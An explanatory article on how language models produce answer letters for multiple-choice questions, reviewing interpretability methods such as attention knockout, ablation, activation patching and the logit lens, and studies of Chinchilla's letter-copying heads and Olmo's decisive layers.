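# How answer letters carry a language model's multiple-choice decision, and how wrong letters compete with the right one

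## How a lettered question becomes one letter, and how the route is traced

A large language model is a program that takes a text and computes a probability for every possible next piece of text. Developers often test these models with multiple-choice questions because software can grade them. The prompt lists options labeled A to D, the model gives its whole answer as a single letter, and a script compares that letter with the answer key.

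Researchers in interpretability, the field that studies the computations inside trained models, have tried to find out how a language model arrives at its answer letter. They block or remove parts of the computation, or replace them with parts from a run on another question, and see how the answer changes. Some report that the decision passes through the letters printed in the prompt, and that the wrong options compete with the right one. How credible these reports are depends on some details of the architecture and the methods.

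### From the prompt to the letter

Consider this prompt:

```
Which planet has the hottest surface?
A. Venus
B. Mercury
C. Mars
D. Jupiter
Answer:
```

The model splits the text into tokens, which are words, fragments of words or punctuation marks. The option letters are the tokens A, B, C and D that label the options, and the option text is the wording after each letter, such as "Venus". The last token of the prompt is, in this example, the colon after "Answer". At that position the model computes the answer letter, which is the letter it will output.

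Most models have one token for "A" and another for "A" with a space in front, and may split the probability between them. Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, therefore ended every prompt with an opening bracket after "Answer:", which concentrated the probability on a single form of each letter.

Each token starts out as a vector, a long list of numbers, and then passes through a stack of layers. Every layer adds two things to the vector at each position:

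$$x_i^{\ell} = x_i^{\ell-1} + a_i^{\ell} + m_i^{\ell}$$

Here $x_i^{\ell}$ is the vector at position $i$ after layer $\ell$, $a_i^{\ell}$ is the output of the attention sublayer, and $m_i^{\ell}$ is the output of a small network (the multilayer perceptron, or MLP) that processes each position separately. Researchers call this running vector the residual stream because the layers only add to it. Only attention moves information between positions, so anything the last token receives about Venus comes through attention.

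A layer contains many attention heads working side by side. Each head computes three vectors for every position, a query, a key and a value, and combines them like this:

$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_h}} + M\right)V$$

Each entry of $QK^{\top}$ scores how well the query at one position matches the key at another, and $d_h$ is the dimension of those vectors. Softmax turns each row of scores into nonnegative weights that add up to one, and each position receives the average of the value vectors under its weights. The causal mask $M$ has a zero in row $r$ and column $c$ when $c$ is at or before $r$, and minus infinity when $c$ comes later. Softmax exponentiates the scores, which turns minus infinity into a weight of zero, so no position receives anything from later tokens.

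After the final layer the model normalises the vector at the last token and multiplies it by an output matrix, the unembedding. The result is one raw score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary. A second softmax turns the logits into probabilities. Experimenters often keep only the four letters, as Ok and Lee (2026), in *Lost in the Prompt Order*, do:

$$P(A) = \frac{e^{z_A}}{e^{z_A}+e^{z_B}+e^{z_C}+e^{z_D}}$$

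If the logits for A, B, C and D are 3, 2, 1 and 0, A has a probability of 64 percent. If B's logit then falls to 0 and the others stay the same, A's probability rises to 81 percent. Any experiment that reports only the probability of the right letter therefore can't distinguish a rise in that letter's logit from a fall in the logits of the wrong letters.

The final vector is a sum, so as long as the normalisation factor stays fixed, each head and each MLP adds a separate amount to each letter's logit. Lieberum and colleagues used this to calculate the contributions of all 5,120 heads in Chinchilla, which has 80 layers of 64 heads, without running the model once per head. They call such a contribution a direct effect. A head's total effect also includes whatever it changes in later layers, so the two can differ a lot.

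### What the mask rules out

Because of the causal mask, the vector at position $t$ depends only on the first $t$ tokens, which Ok and Lee write as $h_t = f(x_{1:t})$. In "A. Venus" the letter comes before the word, so the vector at the letter A cannot hold a judgement of the option text that follows it. Replacing "Venus" with "Mars" leaves that vector unchanged in every layer.

The letter B is in a different position, since "A. Venus" stands in front of it.

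| Position | What comes before it | Option texts it could hold a judgement of |
|---|---|---|
| letter A | the question | none |
| letter B | the question and option A | Venus |
| letter C | the question and options A and B | Venus, Mercury |
| letter D | the question and options A to C | Venus, Mercury, Mars |
| last token | everything | all four |

"Before" refers mainly to dependence, not time, because the model computes all positions of a prompt in parallel, layer by layer. Even in later layers, a position can't use information from the positions after it. In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues explain that activations at a later position are never causal parents of activations at an earlier one.

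The vector at the letter A may still carry information. The question alone may be enough for the model to recall Venus, and the vector at A could carry that expectation, along with the identity of the symbol and its position as the first item of a list. It cannot carry the match between the expectation and the word that follows. That match can first appear at the token "Venus" itself, and then at the line break and the letter B.

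Ok and Lee measured how much accuracy depends on the information available at the option positions. They used reading-comprehension questions, which add a passage to the question and options, and gave 21 models the same material in two orders. Average accuracy was 69.26 percent with the passage first. With the passage last, so that the options could not draw on it, accuracy fell to 54.54 percent, almost the same as with no passage at all. Models whose attention runs in both directions showed practically no gap (0.02 points). Repeating the options after a passage that came last raised accuracy by 8.2 points.

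Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2025), in *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs*, repeated the whole prompt, so that every token in the second copy could draw on all of the first. Across seven commercial models answering without written reasoning, repetition gave a statistically significant gain in 47 of 70 comparisons and a significant loss in none. Padding the prompt to the same length with full stops had no effect. On the multiple-choice tests, the gains were larger when the options came before the question, as expected if the mask is the cause. The table above holds only for the first copy in a repeated prompt, because the letter A in the second copy can carry a judgement of Venus.

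The mask limits what a position can hold but, as Ok and Lee point out, not what the model can answer, since the last token has access to everything and could in principle do all the comparing. Their models evidently don't do this well when there is a passage. A short question about planets requires much less work at the last token.

### Two things an option letter could be doing

Suppose an experimenter finds that the model answers "A" only if the last token has access to the letter A. There are two quite different explanations for this.

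On one account, the model copies the letter as a symbol. It selects Venus elsewhere, and then a head at the last token attends to the letter paired with Venus and copies that letter's identity into the logits. Lieberum and colleagues describe heads of this kind in Chinchilla. The letter's position only has to supply which symbol it is and where it stands in the list, and the causal mask permits both. The model also needs a link between "Venus" and "A", which researchers call symbol binding. The token "Venus" can hold that link because the letter comes before it.

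On the other account, evidence collects at the letters. Earlier positions pass information about each option to its letter, and the model compares the letters at the last token to choose an answer. Suharitdamrong, Awais and colleagues (2026) interpret their results on video and audio models this way in *From Senses to Decisions*. In the relevant prompts, candidate images or audio clips come before the list of options, so the mask allows a letter's position to contain information about how well a candidate fits. But if an option reads "second image", those words come after the letter, so the model cannot yet link the letter to that candidate at that position. In the plain format "A. Venus", the account fails for an option's own letter, because the option text comes after it. To defend the account for this format, a researcher has to look for the evidence at the option text or at the next option's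 letter.

Blocking the right letter should hurt the right answer under both accounts, so that result alone can't distinguish them. An experimenter can test them by changing the state at the letter's position. If the position supplies only a symbol, the change should affect which symbol the model outputs but not which option it chooses. If the position holds evidence, the change should be able to affect which option the model chooses. A model could also do some of both, in different layers.

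### Blocking attention

Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) introduced attention knockout in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* to find the layers at which a model completing "Beats Music is owned by" moves information about the subject and the relation to the last token. They reasoned that if critical information has to move from one position to another, cutting the attention between the two should damage the prediction.

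The cut uses the mask. The experimenter picks a set of source positions $S$, a set of target positions $T$ and a set of layers $L$, and sets

$$M_{ij}^{\ell} = -\infty \quad \text{for all } i \in T,\; j \in S,\; \ell \in L$$

so that in those layers the targets get nothing directly from the sources. To test the letter A in the planet question, $S$ would be the position of that letter and $T$ the last token.

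Cutting one layer is rarely enough, because information can cross in a neighbouring layer and stay in the residual stream. The cut therefore has to cover a window of consecutive layers. Geva and colleagues used nine layers at a time in a GPT-2 model with 48 layers, and five in GPT-J, which has 28. Kim, Kim and Han (2025) also used nine in *Map the Flow* and noted that information gets around a cut that is too narrow. Suharitdamrong and colleagues used seven. The experimenter centres the window on each layer in turn and plots the effect against depth. A wider window lets less information get around the cut, but shows less precisely where the information crosses.

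The usual measure of the effect is the relative change in probability:

$$\Delta p = \frac{p_{\text{after}} - p_{\text{before}}}{p_{\text{before}}}$$

Here $p_{\text{before}}$ is the probability of the letter that the model chose in the undisturbed run, and $p_{\text{after}}$ is the probability of that same letter once the cut is in place. A fall from 0.80 to 0.60 and a fall from 0.40 to 0.30 both give −25 percent. No fall can exceed 100 percent, but the largest possible rise depends on the starting probability. It is 25 percent from 0.80 and 150 percent from 0.40. Kim and colleagues also kept only the questions that the model had answered correctly, as did Suharitdamrong and colleagues. That is sensible for tracing how a model gets an answer right, but it doesn't show what happens when the model gets one wrong.

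A large fall is good evidence that the model needs the direct connection in those layers on these prompts. It does not show whether a symbol or a verdict passed along the connection. Geva and colleagues also distinguish where critical information travels, which they study, from where the model stores it. A knockout with no effect is weak evidence that the information never reaches the last token, because it may arrive through a third position or may have crossed in layers outside the window.

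Blocking attention can also lower accuracy for reasons other than lost information. Ok and Lee took their better order, passage first, and blocked the options from attending to the passage. Accuracy dropped from 69.26 to 42.46 percent, well below the 54.54 percent that the same models reached with the passage last, where the options have no access to the passage either. Lost information can hardly explain the whole drop, and part of it presumably comes from forcing the models into an attention pattern that never occurred in training. Softmax also redistributes the removed attention weight among the remaining positions.

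Attention weights alone are not enough to trace the route, because a high weight need not mean that useful information is moving. Suharitdamrong and colleagues found heavy attention to video tokens in the last layers of one model, but when they masked that attention for the last token, accuracy stayed at exactly 42.24 percent.

### Removing and replacing activations

Ablation overwrites the output of a component, such as one attention head. The choice of replacement matters. Zero ablation, the simplest method, replaces the output with zeros. It is crude because zero has no special meaning in the later layers and may be a value they never otherwise receive. Mean ablation uses the component's average output over a set of prompts. Resampling ablation uses the component's output on another prompt drawn from the same set.

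*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) explains that the last two delete the information that varies across the set of prompts and preserve what is constant. If the set consists of four-option questions with the right answers spread over the letters, a mean-ablated head can still signal that a letter comes next, but it no longer helps determine which one. A zero-ablated head loses both functions, so the experimenter can't tell which loss did the harm.

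A drop in performance after ablation shows that the component was necessary, given that particular replacement. If performance doesn't drop, the component may still matter, because later layers can compensate for its removal. McGrath and colleagues ablated attention layers in a Chinchilla model with 7 billion parameters and found that a later attention layer often increased its own contribution, making up for part of the loss. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) puts this compensation at about 70 percent. A head that does most of the copying in the normal run can therefore look minor when ablated. Resampling is also noisy, so McGrath and colleagues averaged over 15 replacement prompts.

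Activation patching is more selective. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe it as three runs:

1. Run the model on a clean prompt and save its internal states.
2. Run it on a corrupted prompt, one that differs in a chosen respect, and record the output.
3. Run it on the corrupted prompt again, overwrite one internal state with the saved one, and see how far the output moves back towards the clean answer.

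For the planet question, a good corrupted prompt swaps the first two option texts, so that Venus is under B. Everything common to the two prompts cancels out, leaving the difference between "the answer is A" and "the answer is B". Patching the letter A's position between these two prompts can have no effect at any layer, because the mask limits that position to the text up to that letter, which is identical in both. A patch reveals only components that handle what differs between the two prompts, so tracing the letter as a symbol requires another pair, with the same option texts in the same order but different labels.

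The method used to corrupt the prompt also affects the result. Zhang and Nanda compared swapping a key word for a similar one with adding random noise to the word's vector. In a test of factual recall in GPT-2 XL, the peak importance of the middle layers was two to five times as high with noise as with swapping. They recommend swapping because it gives the model the kind of text it could normally receive.

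Patching a clean state into the corrupted run tests whether that state is sufficient to restore the answer, while patching a corrupted state into the clean run tests whether the clean state was necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda show that the two tests can give different results. If either of two heads can copy the chosen letter without the other, corrupting one leaves the answer intact, so neither seems necessary. Restoring one in the corrupted run brings the answer back, so each is sufficient. If the model needs both heads together, each seems necessary and neither is sufficient alone. In a related result for a simplified model, *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves that, without further assumptions, neither the sufficiency that patching measures nor the necessity that ablation measures sets a bound on the other.

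The choice of layer also affects what a patch can show. A state saved from a late layer already contains the results of all the layers that fed into it. If an experimenter patches the last token's residual stream near the top of the model and the answer flips, that shows only that the decision had reached that token by then. Repeating the patch at each layer shows roughly at which layer it gets there.

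Researchers must also choose how to measure a patch's effect. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that adding 2 to one logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it started. Like Zhang and Nanda, they prefer the logit difference, the right letter's logit minus a wrong letter's, which changes by the same amount wherever the logit started. Its weakness for claims about competition is that it also grows when the wrong letter's logit falls and the right letter's doesn't rise, which can happen when a patch does general damage to the model. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore advise checking the individual logits.

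### Reading intermediate states

Two further methods leave the computation alone and only inspect it. The logit lens, which a blogger writing as nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, takes the residual stream at some intermediate layer and sends it straight through the model's own output step, skipping the layers in between:

$$\text{lens}(x^{\ell}) = \text{Norm}(x^{\ell})\,W_U$$

where $W_U$ is the unembedding. At the last token of the planet question this gives, for every layer, the logits that A, B, C and D would get if the model stopped there. A researcher can see at which layer A moves ahead of the others.

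The lens works only for information already in the output format. A model might have computed that the answer is Venus ten layers before the last token's state resembles the letter A, and the lens would not show that earlier result. Geva and colleagues caution that the projection is only an approximation, especially in early layers. The lens is also harder to interpret at positions other than the last token, because training pushes each position to predict its own next token, which after an option letter is usually a full stop.

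A linear probe can find information that is not in output format. The researcher saves the states at one position and layer over many questions, labels each with a property, such as which option is correct, and trains a simple classifier of the form $\text{softmax}(Wh + b)$ to predict the label from the state $h$. If the classifier succeeds on questions it did not train on, the state contains the property in a form that a weighted sum can pick out. If it fails, the state may still contain the property in a more complex form.

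A probe's success does not show that the model uses the property. Later layers ignore much of what a state contains, and the probe may also pick up a regularity in the test questions instead of a judgement by the model. The causal mask provides a check for such regularities. In the format "A. Venus", the state at the letter A cannot contain information from the option text that follows it, so a probe there should predict whether option A is correct no better than the preceding text allows. If it still does well, it has found a pattern in the questions or in the order of the answers.

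## Chinchilla 70B: attention heads that copy the chosen letter

Lieberum and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied how Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model from 2022, finds and outputs the letter in front of an option text once it has selected that text. They did not examine how the model recalls facts. Several later studies of the answer letter build on their work.

### Knowing the answer without finding its letter

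Lieberum and colleagues took their questions from MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), a collection of about 16,000 multiple-choice questions on subjects from high school biology to professional accounting. They tested three sizes of Chinchilla, put five solved examples before each question, and scored every model both by the letters and by the option texts.

| Parameters | Accuracy by letter | Accuracy by text |
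|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 25% | 27% |
| 7 billion | 26% | 32% |
| 70 billion | 68% | 65% |

Guessing would give 25 percent. The middle model scores barely above that by letter but 32 percent by text, so it seems able to identify some correct answers that it can't express as letters. It appears to lack symbol binding, the ability to link each answer to its letter. The largest model doesn't have this problem and scores slightly higher by letter than by text.

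A gap of six points is weak evidence, so the researchers also wrote questions that require no knowledge. Each question gave a fragment of a word, such as "concent", and asked which of four fragments was identical to it. Only the 70-billion-parameter model did better than chance. The smaller models had a loss (the average negative log probability of the right letter) of about 1.39, or ln 4, the same as guessing uniformly among the four letters. They had evidently learned to answer with one of the four letters, but not how to pick the right one.

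Missing knowledge can't explain that failure. The model must first find the matching fragment in the list and then link it to its letter, which is symbol binding. A failure at either step could explain the result, since both give the same score.

Size may not be the cause either. Lieberum and colleagues suspect that multiple-choice questions were rare in the training data, and that the task is not inherently hard for a neural network to learn. If they are right, a smaller model trained on more such questions could learn it, and the table is weak evidence about models from other developers.

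### Scoring a component by its effect on the four letters

To find the parts of the model that produce the letter, the researchers calculated how much each attention head and each MLP directly adds to the logits of A, B, C and D. These raw amounts can mislead. A head that adds 1 to all four logits does nothing to help the model choose between the letters. The researchers therefore subtracted the mean of the four amounts, and called the result the net effect:

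$$\Delta_{\text{net}} = \Delta_{\text{right}} - \frac{\Delta_A+\Delta_B+\Delta_C+\Delta_D}{4}$$

Here $\Delta_A$ is what the component adds to A's logit, and $\Delta_{\text{right}}$ is what it adds to the logit of the right letter. Suppose that A is right, as in the planet question:

| What the head does | Amounts added to A, B, C, D | Mean | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| raises the right letter | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
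| lowers all three wrong letters | 0, −1, −1, −1 | −0.75 | 0.75 |
| lowers one wrong letter | 0, −1, 0, 0 | −0.25 | 0.25 |
| raises all four letters | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 0 |

A head that only adds 1 to the logit for A gets the same score as a head that only subtracts 1 from the logits for B, C and D. Their contributions differ by 1 on every letter, so both heads change the probabilities in the same way if the experimenter counts only the four letters. A high net effect shows that a component favours the right letter over the wrong ones, but it is not evidence that the component promotes the right letter or that wrong letters compete with it. To test either claim, an experimenter has to report the four logits separately.

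Subtracting the mean over the whole vocabulary would distinguish the two heads. Three or four tokens barely change an average over so many, so the head that promotes A would score close to 1 and the head that suppresses B, C and D close to 0. Lieberum and colleagues considered this version, but it also picks up components that only lower the logits of tokens other than the four letters. They chose the mean of the four letters because they wanted to know how the model finds the right letter, not how it recognises that a letter should come next.

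### Forty-five components out of 5,200

The researchers averaged the net effect of every component over 128 prompts from six MMLU topics on which Chinchilla does particularly well, this time leaving out the solved examples. A few components had moderately large effects, and many had small ones. The top 45 components, 32 attention heads and 13 MLPs, accounted for 80 percent of the total positive effect. They make up less than 1 percent of the model's 5,120 heads and 80 MLPs.

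The total includes only positive contributions, so it leaves out components that consistently lowered the right letter's logit relative to the others. For example, if the positive contributions added up to 10 logits and the negative ones to −4, the 45 components would supply 8 of the 10, which is more than the net result of 6. The negative components might push the model towards wrong answers, or they might reduce excess confidence. Lieberum and colleagues suggest that later parts of the model weaken logits that are too strong, but they did not investigate this.

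To measure total effects as well, the researchers patched the output of each of the 45 from one prompt into a run on another, and recorded how far the logits moved towards the right letter of the first prompt. These total effects matched the direct ones only roughly:

- The two components with the largest direct effects had much smaller total effects.
- L24 H18, which is head 18 in layer 24, had a small direct effect and a very large total effect.
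- On prompts where B was right, almost all the components had a negative total effect.

The researchers could not explain the result with B. They suspected that other components compensate when one is patched, which would distort all these measurements. The total effects also varied so much from prompt to prompt that the researchers did not use them to narrow down the list.

Lieberum and colleagues got a clearer result by patching all 45 components together. They ran the model on one prompt, replaced the 45 components' outputs with those from a second prompt, and checked whether the model gave the second prompt's right letter. They compared the loss and accuracy with those of an ordinary run on the second prompt, and with a "random targets" baseline, which scores the same ordinary run against the answer to an unrelated prompt. The patch recovered most of the ordinary run's performance on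 both measures.

Most of what determines the letter on these questions therefore passes through this small set of 45 components. The test doesn't show whether they compute the choice or only pass it on, because the inserted outputs already contained whatever earlier layers had computed about the second prompt.

### From the option text to its letter

To find out what the 32 heads do, the researchers looked at where each one attends from the last token. They multiplied each attention weight by the length of the value vector at that position, because a head copies little from a position whose value vector is short. One group, which they named the correct letter heads, attended to the letter of the right option. This group includes L40 H62, the attention head with the largest direct effect.

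In the planet question, their account of the mechanism would run as follows:

1. L24 H18 attends from the last token to the end of the option text "Venus" and moves information from there to the last token.
2. L40 H62 uses this information to form a query at the last token, which means roughly "the first item in the list".
3. The key at each option letter encodes that letter's place in the list. The query matches the key at A best, so the head attends to A.
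4. The value at A encodes which symbol stands there. The head copies it to the last token, and A's logit rises.

If "Venus" were on the second line instead, L24 H18 would attend to the second option's text, the query would change to "the second item", and L40 H62 would copy B.

The evidence for the first step comes from path patching, in which an experimenter changes a component's output only where one chosen later component receives it. The researchers changed what each component passes to the query of a correct letter head, and recorded where that head then attended. L24 H18 had the most consistent effect, and L19 H51 and L26 H20 also had strong effects. All three, which the researchers call content gatherers, attend to the final tokens of the correct option's text. They sometimes split their attention between several options, perhaps because the model is uncertain. Three more heads with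 strong effects attend mostly to the last two tokens of the prompt, and may amplify the content gatherers' output.

The researchers did not establish how a content gatherer finds the right option text. They guessed that its query holds a condensed form of the question, which leads it to attend to the option text most similar to the question. In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) studied this step in another model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. They split attention scores into contributions from features, which are directions in the residual stream with a recognisable meaning. Their example asked for the year in which World War II ended and offered 1776, 1945 and 1865. Heads at the last token attended to the option with 1945 because "correct answer" features were active there. To test this, they weakened these features on the right option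 and added them to a wrong one, and they report that the effect on the model's answer confirmed the mechanism.

The change applied to all tokens from an option's text up to the start of the next option's text, including the next option's letter. The causal mask allows the model to evaluate the option at these positions. The finding comes from a single question, but it fits what Chinchilla's content gatherers would need.

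For the second and third steps, Lieberum and colleagues looked at how a correct letter head arrives at its attention scores. They split each query and each key into its average over many prompts, written with a bar, and the deviation from that average, written with a $\delta$. The score then has four parts:

$$q \cdot k = \bar{q}\cdot\bar{k} + q_\delta\cdot\bar{k} + \bar{q}\cdot k_\delta + q_\delta\cdot k_\delta$$

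The first two parts use the average key, so they are the same for all four letters and can't favour any of them. The third part shows what the head would do with a query that never changes. If the key at the right letter carried a mark meaning "this is the answer", a constant query could match that mark, and the third part would be highest at the right letter. The researchers found no significant information about the right letter in the third part. Only the fourth part identified the right letter, and it requires a query that changes with the answer.

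The fourth step depends on what the values at the letters contain. MLPs at these positions, mostly after layer 15, build up a signal that identifies the letter, which the correct letter heads can turn into a logit. This signal was practically the same whichever option was right. In these heads, then, neither the key nor the value at a letter seems to show which option is right.

The heads that write the answer attend to the letters, not to the option texts. Lieberum and colleagues therefore reject the design they might have expected, in which the model copies each letter onto its option text and then reads the letter from the text it has chosen.

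### Heads with a fixed preference

The paper describes three more types of head among the 32. Uniform heads attend about equally to all the letters. Single letter heads attend mostly to one particular letter, regardless of which option is right. Amplification heads sit late in the model, attend to the last few tokens, and seem to strengthen information that is already there. The boundaries between the types are blurred.

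The single letter heads in the top 45 must vary their output with the answer to some degree, or some letters must have been correct more often than others in the 128 prompts. Otherwise their average net effect would be zero, and they would not be on the list. For example, a head that adds 1 to B's logit on every prompt has a net effect of 0.75 when B is right and −0.25 when A, C or D is right, which averages to zero if each letter is right equally often. The same holds for any head whose output never varies.

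Both are possible. A head that always attends to D could pick up useful information, because the position of D can contain an evaluation of the first three options. Lieberum and colleagues also consider that several single letter heads might identify the answer together, even if none can alone. In the comments on a post about the paper by Neel Nanda, one of its co-authors, a team member suggested that some single letter heads could be early forms of correct letter heads. The team never investigated this.

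Most of the 13 MLPs contribute strongly when one or two particular letters are right, and contribute little or even negatively when another letter is right. Chinchilla's answer therefore comes from both components that work for any letter and components that work only for some, and its overall accuracy doesn't show how much each kind contributes.

### Is the query really looking for the "Nth item"?

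The researchers collected the queries, keys and values of the correct letter heads on 1,024 prompts and looked for the directions in which they varied most. In each head, three directions accounted for roughly 65 to 80 percent of the variance in the queries and keys, and 80 to 90 percent in the values. When the researchers reduced the queries and keys to these three dimensions, the heads picked out the right letter as well as before. In L40 H62, the keys formed four tight clusters at the corners of a tetrahedron. The queries pointed towards the cluster of the right letter but were more scattered, which the researchers tentatively attributed to uncertainty about the answer.

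Three dimensions are enough for any code that only has to separate four letters, because four points span at most three dimensions once their average is subtracted. The compression shows that these heads need only such a code from their queries and keys to make the selection.

It doesn't show what the four clusters stand for. In an ordinary prompt B is always the second option, so a query for "the second item" and a query for "the letter B" give the same result. To separate them, Lieberum and colleagues changed the prompts but kept the three dimensions that they had found with A, B, C and D:

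| Change to the prompt | Result with the original three dimensions |
|---|---|
| full stops or semicolons instead of line breaks | no significant difference |
| no introductory sentence | no significant difference |
| random capital letters, such as O, E, B and P | the heads recovered a third to a half of the loss |
| the numbers 1 to 4 | Chinchilla itself did badly, and the heads seemed not to contribute |

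The code seems to contain both place in the list and the identity of the letters A to D, because it still worked with O, E, B and P, but less well. A code for place alone should have worked equally well, and a code for the letters A to D alone should have failed. The geometry is consistent with a mixture. With random letters, the queries and keys pointed in roughly the same directions as before but were shorter, which makes the match between them weaker. The test with numbers is harder to interpret because the researchers also had to change the format of the prompt. They noticed that the values at the numbers seemed intact, but the heads barely attended to them.

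The patching experiments also partially rule out that the query refers to an absolute position, such as "token at position 110". The two prompts in each experiment differed in length, so the patch should have worked less well if absolute position were crucial.

In his summary of the work, Nanda called the match with an "Nth item" feature "pretty messy". A plausible reason, from the discussion under his post, is that if the second option is B in nearly every training text, training doesn't reward the model for distinguishing "second option" from "option B". The model could then use both descriptions at once, and perhaps a third, such as "has two wrong answers before it".

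In *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026) found a similar mixture in another task. They gave Llama 3.1-8B prompts that place nine objects in nine boxes labeled with letters, then ask which box holds, for instance, the jam. They studied heads that attend from the last token to the name of the right box. In these heads, they isolated one set of directions for the object's place in the list, usually with two or three dimensions, and another for the object's identity, usually with nine or ten. They then swapped the keys of the right box and a wrong box along these directions. Swapping along either set alone moved some of the attention to the wrong box, and swapping along both moved most of it.

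A code for place among nine boxes could have taken up to eight dimensions, so the number of boxes does not explain why it took only two or three. The parallel with Chinchilla is loose because the identity that matters here is that of the jam, not the letter on the box. Still, the experiment shows that a head can find a letter partly by its place in a list and partly by something else.

### What the letter contributes in Chinchilla

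These results mostly support the account in which an option letter is a symbol to copy. Information about the right option travels from the option text to the last token and shapes the query there. The letter's position supplies the letter's identity and its place in the list, neither of which depends noticeably on which option is right. On this account, if the last token's attention to the letter A were blocked, the model would still choose Venus but could not give its letter. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026), a later study, likewise reports that models choose an option before they link it to a symbol.

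Lieberum and colleagues describe their work on the content gatherers as preliminary. When they patched the attention of the correct letter heads, they took both the query and the keys from the second prompt, so this test alone can't show whether the query or the keys carry the choice. Their conclusion on that point relies on the breakdown of the attention scores. They also studied only topics that Chinchilla handles well, although the questions about word fragments involved mostly the same components.

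One head, L30 H45, may be an exception. The researchers note that a head could find the answer from the letters alone if it ignored every letter after the right option and, among the remaining letters, attended most to the one with the most wrong options before it. If C is right, such a head ignores D and prefers C to A and B. The causal mask permits this because the information required at each letter concerns only the options above it. The researchers consider it plausible that L30 H45 works in a similar way. If so, the letters would supply that head with evidence about the options as well as symbols.

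## The layers in which the answer letter appears

The Chinchilla study identified heads that write the answer letter, but only Google DeepMind could inspect that model. Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Answer, Assemble, Ace*, looked for the layers at which the letter appears in three smaller models that anyone can download. They tested ten models and kept the best of each family: Olmo 0724 7B Instruct and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which both have 32 layers of 32 attention heads, and Qwen 2.5 1.5B, which has 28 layers of 12 heads. Most of the layer numbers they report are for Olmo, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI.

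### A task that requires no knowledge

Two of their three datasets are ordinary tests: MMLU, and HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a short description. The researchers made the third themselves. Each question states the color of something, then asks for that color and offers four lettered choices. For example, a question might state that corn is yellow and then ask what color corn is. Answering doesn't require knowledge of corn, because the question contains the answer, and the model only has to output the letter that goes with "yellow".

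The researchers also asked the same questions without options. Every model named the right color every time, so a model that fails the lettered version has a problem with the multiple-choice format. The word-fragment questions for Chinchilla had the same purpose but lacked this check. In both tests, a model that fails may be unable to find the right option in the list or unable to link it to its letter.

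The researchers wrote four versions of every question, with the right option in a different place in each, so that a preference for one letter would not be mistaken for skill. A model that always answers "A" gets 25 percent of them right. The researchers also repeated everything with the symbols Q, Z, R, X and with the numbers 1 to 4.

Olmo scored 100 percent on the color questions, 62.4 percent on HellaSwag and 53.5 percent on MMLU when the prompt used the letters A to D and included three solved examples. Its errors on the two harder tests therefore probably come from the questions, not the format.

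### Layer 24

The main experiment uses the patch described earlier for the planet question, with Venus under A in one prompt and under B in the other. The researchers copied Olmo's residual stream at the last token from the second version into the first, one layer at a time, and recorded the final scores of all four letters. They used only questions that the model answered correctly in both versions.

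Patches in the early layers left the answer unchanged. On HellaSwag, patching layers 22 and 23 had a small effect. At layer 24 the answer changed to the letter from the other version, and the remaining layers did not reverse it. Layer 24 was also decisive on the color questions, although they are much easier for Olmo.

Patching the attention and MLP outputs separately showed that the effect at layer 24 comes mainly from attention, specifically from a single head. The researchers plot the letters' average scores after each patch, which shows how strong the effect is but not the share of questions on which that head can change the answer.

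Moving Venus from the first line to the second changes both its place and its letter, and the head could be passing on either. To help separate the two, the researchers swapped states between a lettered and a numbered version of the same question, with the right option in the same place in both. Only the symbol differed, and the decisive layer was 29. If the state after layer 24 had already contained the symbol, the patch should have worked there too. Wiegreffe and colleagues therefore suggest, as one possible explanation, that layer 24 encodes the place of the right option and layer 29 encodes the symbol at that place.

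That order would match Chinchilla, where some heads bring information about the chosen option to the last token and the correct letter heads then copy that option's letter. But Wiegreffe and colleagues don't report where Olmo's layer-24 head attends, so the order of the two steps is the only evidence for the similarity.

### How the letter's score rises

The researchers also applied the logit lens at the last token to find where the chosen letter's score rises. It rose most at layers 26 and 29. So between layers 24 and 26, the state at the last token already determines the answer, but the lens barely shows it. Wiegreffe and colleagues suspect that the model needs a couple of layers to turn the information into a high score for a letter.

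The split between attention and MLPs is clear in these layers:

- The attention sublayers at layers 26, 27 and 29 widen the gap between the chosen letter and the next best one.
- The MLPs raise all four letters by about the same amount, so they help the model to answer with a letter but hardly affect which letter it is.

Attention does this with about 67 million parameters per layer, half as many as an MLP's 135 million, but unlike an MLP it can fetch a symbol from elsewhere in the prompt. In Chinchilla, by contrast, most of the important MLPs favored one or two letters.

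In each layer, only one to four of Olmo's 32 heads noticeably change the score of any letter. The heads that separate the letters from each other are mostly the same ones, and some of them do so only for particular letters.

The gap between the right letter and the wrong ones can grow because the right letter rises or because the wrong ones fall, and the difference matters for the question of competition. Wiegreffe and colleagues report logits as well as probabilities, so their results can distinguish the two. The chosen letter's logit rises strongly, and the other letters' logits fall slightly after layer 24. A head that copies one letter and lowers the rest would produce this pattern by itself. The small fall is therefore weak evidence of competition, and it doesn't show that a wrong option ever lowers the right letter's score.

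When the prompt includes solved examples, the last three layers raise the scores of all the answer letters, and the chosen letter's score rises so far above everything else that it gets almost all the probability. Without examples this doesn't happen, although accuracy is similar. A letter's probability therefore depends partly on how clearly the prompt calls for a letter. An experiment that measures effects in probabilities could give different results with and without examples even if the model chooses in the same way.

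### Symbols other than A to D

When the options were labeled Q, Z, R and X, Olmo and Qwen first gave noticeable probability to A, B, C and D, even though none of these were labels in the prompt. They then switched abruptly to the prompt's labels, Olmo at layer 29 and Qwen at layer 23. The labels O, E, B and P had a similar effect. When the options were numbered 1 to 4, Olmo's scores for A to D stayed negligible.

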